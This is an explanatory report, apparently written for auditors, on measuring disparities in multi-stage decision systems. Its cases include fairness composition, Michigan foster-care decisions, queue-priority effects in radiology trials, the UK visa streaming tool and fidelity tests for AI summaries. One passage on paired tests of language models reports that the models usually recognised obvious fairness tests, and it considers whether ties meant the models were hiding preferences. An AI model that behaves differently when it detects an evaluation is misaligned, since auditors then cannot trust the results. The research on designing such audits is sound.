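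A later stage can't always correct a disparity created by an earlier one. If only one minority candidate gets an interview, hiring that person may still leave the group underrepresented. A later stage can also undo an earlier improvement. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a company with 100 applicants, 10 of them from a minority group, interviews 20 and hires 2. Giving qualified minority applicants three times the majority's chance of an interview raises the expected number of minority interviewees from 2 to 5. If the people who make the final choice then favour majority candidates by three to one, the expected number of minority hires is 0.2, the same as with no preference at either stage, though the company could still truthfully advertise its interview figures.

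Two groups can have the same average chance at every stage and still get different overall results. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example that works for college applications. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of admission to a college. In another group, half are certain to get in and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 93.75% of the first group get in somewhere, compared with 87.5% of the second, because people who are certain of a place gain nothing from a second application.

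Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as something of a technicality, since the second application brings individuals' chances closer together. A group average can therefore show a new disparity even when no two people's chances have moved further apart. They also show that components that look unfair alone can combine into a fair system, and they conclude that testing components one at a time can't safely establish whether a system is fair.

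The problem gets worse when a later decision depends on who else got through. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that picks teams and later promotes the best performer on each one. Similar candidates have the same chance of joining a team, and the manager compares team members fairly. But if the company usually puts minority candidates on a team with a more qualified colleague, perhaps to give them a mentor, they will seldom be promoted. Dwork and colleagues prove that this kind of unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages. The benefits office would run the same risk if it grouped claims into batches and officers penalised the worst few in each batch.

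Dwork and colleagues also distinguish between outcomes among everyone who entered the pipeline and outcomes only among people who passed the first stage. When officers wrongly penalise 18% in B, the two groups have equal rates by the first measure (45 in 4,750) but very different rates by the second (10% against 18%). They suggest that the measure for everyone may suit stages that follow each other quickly, such as résumé screening and an interview, if only the final result matters to people. The measure for those who passed matters more when the second decision comes much later, as with a promotion. A benefits audit should report both, because a review is a burden even when it ends without a penalty.

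### Direct and inherited disparity

A gap that an auditor finds at one stage may have started at an earlier one. An officer who treats identical files identically can still produce unequal outcomes if the files describe one group's claims less favourably. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) divides total discrimination, the difference in outcomes between equally qualified people from different groups, into two parts. Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people from different groups when all the other information the decision-maker has is the same. Systemic discrimination is the rest, and is inherited from decisions made elsewhere.

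They illustrate this with an invented clinic, where a nurse takes down each patient's history and a physician then decides whether to recommend a test for bowel cancer. Three economists study the clinic and disagree:

- One gives the physician identical files for Black and white patients, and finds that white patients are somewhat less likely to get a recommendation.
- Another has Black and white patients tell the nurse identical histories, and finds that white patients are slightly more likely to get one. The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language.
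- The last compares patients who have the same cancer status, and finds that white patients are much more likely to get one. Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, because their families had less contact with doctors.

All three are correct, but they define "equally qualified" differently, and an auditor also has to choose a definition. If the benefits office compares claims with the same risk score, its selection stage has no disparity, because everyone faces the same cut-off. If it compares correct claims, the disparity is 9.5% against 5.3%. An agency may be right that it treats equal scores equally, but the complaint is usually about how people got their scores.

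Bohren and colleagues also designed an experiment, the iterated audit, to measure the inherited part. The study's public registration, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), describes an early version in which 208 hiring managers each rated four fictitious résumés drawn from three sets. Set A had distinctively white names, and set B had distinctively Black names with the same distribution of work experience. Set C also had distinctively Black names, but its work experience reflected an earlier study in which Black applicants got less far in hiring than equally qualified white applicants.

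Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A. The difference between A and B, which measures direct discrimination, was small and not statistically significant, so most of the gap came from the difference in work experience. The managers knew about the earlier study and how it had shaped the résumés, but did not adjust their ratings to compensate. A conventional test with identical résumés would have compared only A with B and missed most of the gap.

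Bohren and colleagues describe two field experiments in the version published in 2025. In one, they report, racial discrimination built up over several rounds of hiring. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain the experience that later employers rewarded.

An inherited disparity can start long before an agency's first stage. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economic literature, notes that it may come from earlier in a person's life or from another area of it. The benefits office can't correct unequal schooling, but it can find out whether its online form is harder for one group to complete.

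### Foster care decisions in Michigan

The most thorough measurement of a disparity across two stages is in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than 200,000 calls to Michigan's child abuse hotline. People make the decisions at both stages. A screener talks to the caller, typically for about 15 minutes, and sends roughly 60% of cases for investigation. An investigator then visits the family and has up to 30 days to complete the case. About 3.4% of investigated children go into foster care.

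Baron and colleagues compared Black and white children who had the same potential for further maltreatment if they stayed at home. They measured that potential by whether there was a new investigation within six months.

| Outcome | How much higher the rate was for Black children | As a share of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Screener sends the case for investigation | 5.0 percentage points | 8% |
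| Investigator places an investigated child in care | 1.7 percentage points | 50% |
| Call ends in foster care | 1.1 percentage points | 55% |

They then divided the 55% gap between the two stages. Let S be the rate at which cases pass the first stage and D the rate at which those cases get the final outcome. The gap across the pipeline is

gap = (gap in S) × D + (gap in D) × S

The formula works only if D comes from one group and S from the other, but the auditor can choose which group supplies which. Suppose officers in the benefits office wrongly penalised 12% of the correct claims they reviewed in A and 10% in B, or 54 people in A and 25 in B, a gap of 29. Selection sent 200 more people to review from A than from B. At B's rate of 10%, those extra reviews account for 20 of the 29, or 69%. At A's rate of 12%, they account for 24, or 83%. Both answers are valid, so an auditor should report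 both.

In Michigan, Baron and colleagues attributed 12.5% of the gap to screeners by one calculation and 18.6% by the other. The screeners' share is small partly because few investigations end in foster care. About 3% of investigations of white children do, so five extra investigations per 100 calls lead to only about 0.15 extra placements. But that share counts only foster care, and an investigation can frighten a family even if the child stays at home. The screeners' decisions caused more investigations of Black children who were at no greater risk than white children.

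### How random assignment fills in missing outcomes

The comparison requires knowing which children were at risk at home, and nobody can observe this for a child who went into foster care. Baron and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that Michigan assigns screeners and investigators to cases in a way that is close to random. The hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, and local offices mostly assign investigators in rotation.

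If a screener's calls almost never ended in foster care, nearly all of the children would stay at home, and the records would show whether they were maltreated again. Because calls reach screeners more or less at random, these children would resemble the children in all the other calls, so the share maltreated again would be a good estimate of the share at risk overall. No screener is quite that lenient, but many come close. Baron and colleagues plotted screeners' placement rates against later maltreatment among the children left at home, and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. They estimated that 12.9% of Black children and 14.1% of white children in all calls were at risk.

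With that estimate, they could work out how screeners had treated the children at risk:

share of at-risk children investigated = 1 − (at-risk children screened out ÷ all at-risk children)

The records show how many screened-out children were later maltreated, and the estimate gives the total number at risk. If 140 of 1,000 children were at risk and screeners screened out 50 of them, the screeners sent the other 90, or 64% of those at risk, for investigation.

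The method depends on two main assumptions. One is that assignment is close to random, at least among calls in the same shift or cases from the same area and year. Baron and colleagues removed sexual abuse cases, which tend to go to experienced investigators, and repeat reports, which often go back to the same investigator. In the remaining cases, the children's characteristics did not predict whether they got a strict or a lenient screener.

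The other assumption is that screeners and investigators affect later maltreatment only through the decision to place a child in care. This is less likely to hold for investigators, who can refer parents to services such as parenting classes, and whose visits may change how parents behave. Baron and colleagues therefore estimated the investigators' disparity without this assumption and got a range of 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, below their main estimate of 1.7. They also calculated that, even if the services had very large effects, parents would have to take them up about 60% of the time to account for the whole disparity. The take-up rate for one common programme was 5% to 10%.

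A new investigation is also an imperfect measure of maltreatment. If people report Black families more readily, the measure will overstate the risk to Black children. Baron and colleagues would then have compared Black children with white children who were in more danger, and so underestimated the disparity.

The usual statistical method, which adjusts for recorded characteristics such as age and the type of allegation, gives smaller disparities of 3.7 percentage points for screeners and 1.0 for investigators. When Baron and colleagues accounted for risk at home, the disparities were 5.0 and 1.7 points.

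Among children at risk at home, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children went into care. Among children not at risk, the gap was only about half a percentage point and not statistically significant. Earlier research in Michigan had found that foster care improved outcomes for children in borderline cases, so Baron and colleagues suggest, surprisingly, that the system may be failing white children by leaving them in danger. This interpretation assumes that foster care is beneficial, which may not be true elsewhere, and they did not account for the harm separation does to parents. But an auditor who assumed that the group with more placements was the one being harmed could have recommended a change that left more Black children at risk.

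The benefits office has no strict and lenient selectors to compare, so it would rely on its random checks of unselected claims instead.

### Changing one attribute and running the case again

Counting outcomes can show where a disparity arises but not what causes it. Auditors can check one possible cause with a paired test, in which they change a single attribute of a case, such as the applicant's name, and run it through the stage again. Researchers have long tested employers this way by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the name.

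At a stage with a cut-off, the auditor needs to see whether the case crosses it. The benefits claim in 1,004th place would have reached an officer if a different name had raised its score slightly. The same rise would have made no difference to a claim in 5,000th place. The average change in score can therefore look negligible even if the outcome changes for many cases near the cut-off.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran paired tests on five language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 fictitious profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave every profile 40 names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications at a time. The researchers made 40,726 requests to the models.

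An earlier benchmark on charitable aid suggested that the format of a test could reverse its result. Models in that study favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but ranked some of them lower in side-by-side comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

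Being listed first did improve an applicant's ranking, by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. Both effects are small, and the difference between them is too uncertain to say that position mattered more. Still, an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake an effect of position for one of race.

The models also usually identified an obvious fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed them a request to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, and asked what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of open-ended answers, and in 100% of answers when this was a multiple-choice option. They had also ranked the four applications equally every time.

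The models also gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those sets fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore mean that the applications were the same, rather than that the models were hiding a preference. Either way, such a test reveals little about how a model ranks applicants who differ in quality, as real ones do. To get usable rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed strong and weak applications and balanced the names across many lists. The models then volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

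They planted artificial penalties in the triage rankings to see whether the method would find them, a check worth copying. The method estimated a planted penalty of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. A finding of no difference is therefore stronger evidence against a large penalty than against a small one.

Vohra and Ravikiran also traced a false alarm in their own data. With reworded instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by about a third of a standard deviation relative to white applicants' ratings. The test schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications, and the effect disappeared when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications.

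All this applies to short instructions given to a model by itself, with names as the only sign of race or gender. An agency's system will have its own instructions, rules and cut-off, so the agency should run its paired tests through the stage it actually uses.

### Auditing each decision separately

A paired test can also use real cases. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August, describes a way to do this for every applicant. The auditor sets the applicant's protected attributes, and any known proxies for them, to the values of the group with the higher success rate. The system then scores the altered application. If s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one, the shift is

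Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

A negative shift means the attributes lowered the applicant's score. The method flags a case if the original and altered scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. It needs only two scores per applicant and no access to the model's internals.

Barach tried it on a model trained on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as if it were a decision to advance a job applicant. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether a person was 40 or over. Resetting these inputs changed 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of cases, a person the model had rejected would have advanced. One such person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3.

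Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the people harmed in this way, compared with 6% if reviewers picked people by group. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because "harmed" here means that the altered score crosses the cut-off, so an auditor who has calculated both scores can already list everyone harmed. No outside evidence showed which decisions were unfair.

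A factor can have a large influence on a score without changing the decision. Barach tested a measure based on how much of a person's score came from protected attributes, and it was worse than chance at identifying changed decisions. It gave high values to people so far below the cut-off that no change to those attributes could have helped them.

The method's main weakness is that it misses any proxy the auditor doesn't supply. Barach's models treated education and working hours as legitimate qualifications, but these also differ between groups. Before correction, women in the census data advanced at 0.08 times the rate of men. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio to 0.45, still far below the 0.80 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. With COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, the ratio between Black and white defendants rose only from 0.65 to 0.70. Most of that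 disparity came through features that the method had left alone.

Barach trained both models for the study, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how large they would be in commercial hiring software. The method also assumes a fixed cut-off. In the benefits office, the auditor would instead have to rerun the whole ranking for each altered claim, as in a replay.

Finally, suppose the benefits office's model uses postcodes but never receives a claimant's group, and people in A mostly live in a few districts. A paired test that changed only the group would find no effect on any claim, although the model still selects 450 correct claimants from A and 250 from B. If the gap closed when the auditor also changed the postcode, that would identify postcodes as the source. The office would then have to decide whether a postcode is a good enough reason to investigate someone.

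## Measuring the effect of position in a queue or list

Even when every case reaches a reviewer, the position an AI system gives a case can affect how long it waits, how carefully the reviewer reads it and which checks staff run on it. These effects often change together, but an auditor has to measure them separately because they need different remedies. In the invented benefits office, the claim ranked third reached an officer on the first morning of the month, and its rank may also have made her more suspicious of the bank statements. Hiring more officers would shorten the wait, but the new officers might be just as suspicious of a claim ranked third.

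### How priority changes waiting times

Queueing theory can roughly forecast waiting times before a trial. Suppose cases arrive at random, and a single reviewer takes an average of six minutes per case and is busy 90% of the time. An AI system flags some cases, which go to the front of the queue and take up 10% of the reviewer's time. The reviewer finishes the current case before starting a flagged one.

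Let ρ be the share of time the reviewer is busy, ρ₁ the share spent on flagged cases, and R the average time a new case waits for the reviewer to finish the case in hand. The average waits are then

first come, first served: W = R / (1 − ρ)

flagged cases, with priority: W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

other cases, with priority: W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

The simplest models assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. A review in progress then has an average of six minutes left, however long it has already lasted. The reviewer is busy when 90% of new cases arrive, so R, the average time a new case waits for the current review to finish, is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 minutes.

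| Average wait in minutes | Reviewer busy 90% of the time | Reviewer busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 54 | 6 |
| With priority: flagged cases | 6 | 3.3 |
| With priority: other cases | 60 | 6.7 |

Priority doesn't change the average wait. At 90% utilisation, one case in nine is flagged. Flagged cases wait 6 minutes on average and the others wait 60, so the overall average is (6 + 8 × 60) / 9 = 54 minutes, the same as without priority. Flagged cases wait 48 minutes less on average, and the others wait 6 minutes more.

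A serious case that the AI misses therefore waits 60 minutes, up from 54 before the AI was introduced. If the AI flags 90% of serious cases, their average wait still falls to 11.4 minutes, but an auditor who reports only that average will overlook the longer wait for the other 10%.

When the reviewer is busy only half the time, the order of the queue hardly matters. A flagged case is reviewed less than three minutes sooner, and a missed one 40 seconds later. An agency with that much spare capacity has little reason to buy a system that reorders its queue.

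Waiting times also depend on how many cases the AI flags. If flagged cases took up half of the busy reviewer's time instead of a tenth, flagged cases would wait 10.8 minutes and unflagged cases would wait 108 minutes. A serious case that the AI missed would then wait twice as long as it would without the AI.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled how AI triage changes waiting times in a radiology department. The US Food and Drug Administration, where they work, has cleared more than 87 devices that move suspicious scans up the queue, most of which look for a single condition. In one scenario, an AI system flagged brain scans that seemed to show a blocked artery, while no system looked for bleeding around the brain, which is also urgent. The time saved for patients with a blocked artery was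 greatest when the AI wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that point, patients with bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without AI. Flagging even more scans reduced the time saved and raised the delay for patients with bleeding to about 50 minutes.

### What the formulas assume

The formulas above assume one reviewer, a steady flow of cases, the same average review time for flagged and unflagged cases, and nobody leaving the queue before review. They also assume that the AI doesn't change how long a review takes. Different assumptions can change the waits a great deal. If every review took exactly six minutes, R would be 2.7 minutes and every wait in the table would halve. If the reviewer set aside the current case whenever a flagged one arrived, flagged cases would wait only 40 seconds on average.

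*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) lists other local facts that affect the time saved, including how common the disease is, how many radiologists are on site, and how often emergencies arrive that outrank the AI's flags. A supplier's figure from one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the time saved at another. The model doesn't apply to the benefits office, because the office selects 1,000 claims once a month instead of receiving them at random times. A claim's rank there determines the day an officer opens it.

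An auditor should check any forecast against logged times, and log when a reviewer opened each case as well as when they finished it. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* separates the wait before a radiologist opens an X-ray from the time spent on the report. This separation matters because the study uses AI both to reorder the list and to help write the reports, and either could reduce total turnaround time.

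The auditor should also record whether a flag reorders the list or only displays a notification. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which systems that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for systems that only displayed a notification.

### LungIMPACT

Faster reviews help people only if they make something else happen sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of LungIMPACT, a randomised trial that tested this for lung cancer. The trial ran at five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024 and used chest X-rays requested by family doctors. An AI system called qXR checked every X-ray for abnormalities.

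The researchers randomly assigned weekdays at each site to have AI priority on or off. When it was on, the software alerted staff to suspected abnormal X-rays so that they could read them immediately. When it was off, X-rays waited their usual turn, but the person who read them still saw the AI's findings. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, 45,987 of them from days with AI priority on.

| Median time from X-ray to | Priority off | Priority on |
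|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant. The time to a CT scan, a more detailed scan that usually follows a suspicious X-ray, is longer than the time to diagnosis because the two rows cover different people. The CT row includes 13,347 scans, many done months later for unrelated reasons, while the diagnosis row covers only the 558 people who had lung cancer. For CT scans done within 14 days of the X-ray, the median time was eight days in both groups.

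Because readers saw the AI's findings on all days, the comparison separates the effect of priority from any help the AI gave them in spotting a tumour. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether diagnosis is faster with AI than without it.

Woznitza and colleagues call the lack of any effect conclusive. That is fair for CT scans, where the 95% interval runs from a 7% reduction in time to a 2% increase. For diagnosis times, the interval runs from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

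The 13 hours saved on reports may overstate what a hospital would gain by prioritising flagged X-rays every day. The median reporting time was about two days, so some X-rays from "off" days would still have been waiting when flagged ones from an "on" day moved ahead of them. The trial could therefore have slowed the "off" group as well as speeding up the "on" group, which is an example of interference between cases.

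### Why the gain disappeared

The thirteen hours saved were about 1% of the 46 days it took to reach a diagnosis. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten days, so it could not have detected this saving even if every patient had been diagnosed thirteen hours sooner. A ten-day benefit would have required the faster report to speed up later steps as well.

The researchers had hoped for this, but the steps after the X-ray report had queues of their own. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," the lead investigator, Nick Woznitza, said in a statement from the hospital trust UCLH (2026). The later steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. The national guideline calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably the same day. Only 477 scans in the whole trial took place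 within 72 hours, split almost equally between "on" and "off" days.

Interviews at the five trial sites suggest why the results might differ elsewhere. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports that one department offered same-day CT scans before it had the AI, so its staff saw little for the tool to improve. At another, a radiologist said that each extra same-day scan delayed a scan for somebody else.

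Priority also doesn't help a patient whose X-ray the reader then judges normal. In 53 of the 558 cancer cases, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report had not. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and those cancers may have been harder to see. Still, the 68-day difference is far larger than any improvement from priority.

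### Two trials that changed more than the order

An earlier trial, with the same lead researcher and no AI, found a much larger effect. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) describe the trial, radioX, in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*. They randomly assigned half-day sessions at one London hospital in 2017 and 2018 to either immediate reporting, in which a radiographer read the X-ray before the patient left, or standard reporting within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with standard reporting.

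Faster reporting can't explain that difference by itself. Standard reports took a median of one hour, so immediate reporting saved only about an hour at that step. Radiographers also offered a same-day CT scan to everyone in the immediate group whose X-ray looked suspicious. The trial therefore changed what happened after the report, which LungIMPACT deliberately did not do.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Only 49 people in radioX had lung cancer, and the researchers replaced their planned main outcome, the time to treatment, with the time to diagnosis. The median was also 63 days at a nearby hospital that used standard reporting, which offers some support, but that figure is based on only 11 cancers.

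AI alerts have also sped up treatment where staff could act on them at once. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied 243 stroke patients at four Houston-area hospitals. All had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. The hospitals switched on the software one at a time, in random order except that the teaching hospital went last. This design lets researchers compare patients before and after each switch while checking for a general improvement over time.

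The time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2), from about 100 minutes. Besides flagging scans, the software sent an alert to the whole team's phones, often before the images had appeared on the hospital's own system, and the same app let everyone view the scan and exchange messages. Staff also knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. The trial measured the combined effect of all these features, so the reduction can't be credited to the detection algorithm alone.

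Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant difference in patients' ability to live independently after 90 days, though the trial was too small to rule one out. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%. They could not clearly explain this drop, which seems too large for an 11-minute difference. The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show what happened to those who never had it and whose blocked artery the software missed, or to other patients whose scans waited while the team dealt with an alert.

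These trials show why an auditor should time every step up to the outcome that matters to the person. If the benefits office's ranking brought a claim to an officer ten days earlier, but the office made all its payments on the last day of the month, the claimant might gain nothing.

### Attention within a list

Position can also affect who is chosen from a list when nobody is waiting. A recruiter with a list of 30 applicants will probably start at the top, and may stop before reaching the bottom. Measuring this effect requires changing the order without changing the applicants. Comparing success rates by position isn't enough, because a good ranking puts the strongest applicants first, and they would be more likely to succeed in any position.

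Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju measured how list position affects hiring choices in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021). Participants acted as employers and hired from ranked lists built with data from TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Some lists used a "fair ranking" algorithm that moves candidates from underrepresented groups up the list. The algorithm generally led participants to choose more of those candidates, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of job and the candidates' profiles. An agency therefore can't assume that a higher place will help every group equally in every job.

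Studies of other lists help show how position affects people's choices. In *It's Good to Be First* (2017), Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues examined a weekly email of new economics papers listed in effectively random order. Readers were about 30% more likely to view the first paper and later to cite it. Most were experts choosing what to read in their own field, so expertise does not necessarily prevent the effect.

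Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) used searches on the travel site Expedia that listed hotels in random order. A higher place made people more likely to click on a hotel, but once they had clicked, it did not make them more likely to book. Her result separates two parts of a choice:

Pr(chosen) = Pr(opened) × Pr(chosen | opened)

In Ursu's hotel study, position affected only whether people opened a listing. Officers at the benefits office open all 1,000 selected claims, so position can only affect how they judge a claim once it is open, perhaps because they expect the top claims to be faulty or are tired by the end of the day. The study is therefore weak evidence about benefits officers, and more relevant to recruiters who choose which profiles to open.

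### Swapping neighbours at random

An auditor can measure the effect of position in a live system by randomly swapping neighbouring cases. Radlinski and Joachims proposed a version of this method for search engines in 2006. The software divides each list into neighbouring pairs, starting at random from the first or second place, and gives each pair a 50% chance of being swapped. Over many lists, this tests every pair of neighbouring places. No case moves more than one place, so the risk of harm is small.

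Suppose a hiring platform does this with the top two places on 1,000 lists, and recruiters invite these shares of candidates to an interview:

| | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate the AI ranked first | 50% | 44% |
| Candidate the AI ranked second | 42% | 36% |

Without any swaps, the platform would see only that recruiters invited 50% of the candidates in first place and 36% of those in second, a gap of 14 percentage points. With the swaps, it can also see that moving either candidate from second place to first raises the invitation rate by 6 points, and that the other 8 points reflect differences between the candidates. With 1,000 lists, the 6-point estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points.

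Swapping neighbouring cases works well at the top of a list or at a page break, where one place can make a large difference, but badly for gradual effects. If officers in a benefits office became less strict as they worked down the list, and the penalty rate fell by 10 points between the first claim and the thousandth, the average difference between neighbours would be only 0.01 points. A year of swaps covering 6,000 pairs would have a margin of error of nearly 2 points, which is too large to detect that difference.

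A better test for the benefits office would be to shuffle each day's claims. The office handles about 50 claims a day, so no claimant would wait more than a few extra hours, and the auditor could compare decisions made early and late in the day on claims of similar quality. The auditor would learn more from shuffling the whole month's list, but that could delay an urgent claim by weeks.

The auditor also needs to decide whether any rank or score on the screen should change when a claim is moved. If a claim moves from third place to thirtieth but still carries the label "rank 3", the test measures the effect of its place in the day's work. If the label changes too, the test also captures what the officer infers from the rank. The software should not swap the claims in 1,000th and 1,001st place, because that would change which one gets reviewed.

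### Scrutiny and the UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red according to risk. Officers made the decisions, and the department described the rating as a guide. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) published figures for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017:

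| Rating | Applications | Refused | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, these targets allow six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Officers were also expected to do more on amber and red applications, which could mean verifying documents, phoning employers or interviewing sponsors in Britain.

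Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones, but that ratio doesn't measure the tool's influence. Red applications may have been weaker to begin with. The extra checks may have uncovered problems that officers would also have found in green applications if they had looked. Or the colour itself may have made officers more inclined to refuse. The campaign groups that challenged the tool in court cited the gap as evidence of this last effect, known as confirmation bias, but an accurate tool could produce the same gap without biasing anyone.

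Other evidence suggests that the colour did matter. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. The rules also made it easier to agree with the tool than to disagree. *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, by the independent inspectorate for borders and immigration (ICIBI), found that officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one if nobody had run extra checks or received adverse information. An officer with a daily target therefore had a practical reason to follow the colour, even without any bias.

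Officers clearly did not follow the ratings automatically. They granted almost half of the red visit applications at Croydon. For applications to settle in Britain, they granted 72% of the reds and only 63% of the ambers, the opposite of what the ratings would predict. Inspectors who watched officers at work for the later report saw one grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence. The inspectors were less confident about the green track. With nearly all green applications granted and high daily targets, it was "less clear" that officers were assessing each one on its merits, according to a passage quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service.

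Accounts of the case sometimes exaggerate the gap by combining figures from the two inspections. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) compares a success rate of 99.5% for green applications with 48.59% for red. The green figure is for African visitors in August 2019, while the red figure is for Croydon's visit applications in early 2017. Among African visitors in 2019, 55% of red applications succeeded.

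### How scrutiny feeds back into the score

The streaming tool used nationality as a factor and automatically rated applications from certain nationalities red. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a nationality could be treated this way because of a high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as breaches such as overstaying. Refusals of red-rated applications could therefore help keep a nationality rated red.

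Different levels of checking can make one group look riskier than another, even if the officers are unbiased. Suppose two nationalities each send 1,000 applications, and officers should refuse 100 from each. The first nationality's applications get quick checks, which catch 40 of the 100, and the second's get full checks, which catch 90. The recorded refusal rates are then 4% and 9%. A tool that learns from those records would rate the second nationality as more than twice as risky, although the true rate is 10% for both. An auditor can detect this by giving a random sample from both groups the same checks.

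The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, argued in their legal challenge that the tool discriminated unlawfully and that this feedback made its results irrational. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported that the Home Office said it did not accept the allegations.

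The Home Office's replacement system still sorts visit visa applications. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes a first version that asked about past travel, the cost of the trip, employment and the length of stay. Applications that met at least three of these four criteria went to a junior officer, and the rest went to a more senior one. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer examination, this time alongside the new routing system. Neal's inspectors found that, overall, officers were deciding applications on their merits. According to *An inspection of overstayers*, which covers a 2025 inspection, the department still maintains that the system is not a decision-making tool.

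To find out how much a track influences decisions, the Home Office could vary the checks and the rating separately. It could give a random sample of low-risk applications the full checks and compare their refusal rate with that of other low-risk applications. For another random sample, it could keep the usual checks but hide the rating from the officer. The second test would have been difficult with the old streaming tool, because the colour rating determined whether a manager's approval was needed. An officer who tried to grant a red application would have learned its rating when the system asked for that approval.

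## Testing AI summaries of the evidence

The Home Office could hide a visa rating from an officer, because the officer can decide the application without it. A summary is harder to withhold, because it may be the officer's first account of the evidence. An auditor has to check whether the summary matches the file and whether it changes what officers decide.

### How a true summary can mislead

In the invented benefits office, the AI summary of the claim ranked third left out the claimant's letter about a friend repaying a loan. Suppose the whole summary read:

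> The claimant received two payments of £400 that she did not declare as income. She had an overpayment in 2024. She works 12 hours a week, and her payslips match her claim.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but an officer who read only the summary would not know about the loan, or that the claimant had reported the 2024 overpayment herself. The summary opens with the payments and leaves the payslips until last, so the officer may be suspicious before reaching them. The words "did not declare as income" also make a loan repayment sound like hidden wages. A search for false statements would not find these problems of omission, emphasis, order and tone.

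### Comparing the summary with the file

In a fidelity test, the auditor reads the whole file before seeing the summary and lists the material facts, meaning those that could change the decision. The auditor then scores each fact as kept, dropped or altered, and marks as added anything in the summary that the file doesn't support.

| Fact in the file | In the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant received two payments of £400 and did not declare them | Present | Kept |
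| Her letter explains that a friend was repaying a loan | Missing | Dropped |
| Last year's bank statements show £800 going to that friend | Missing | Dropped |
| She reported an overpayment herself in 2024 | "She had an overpayment in 2024" | Altered |
| Her payslips match her claim | Present | Kept |

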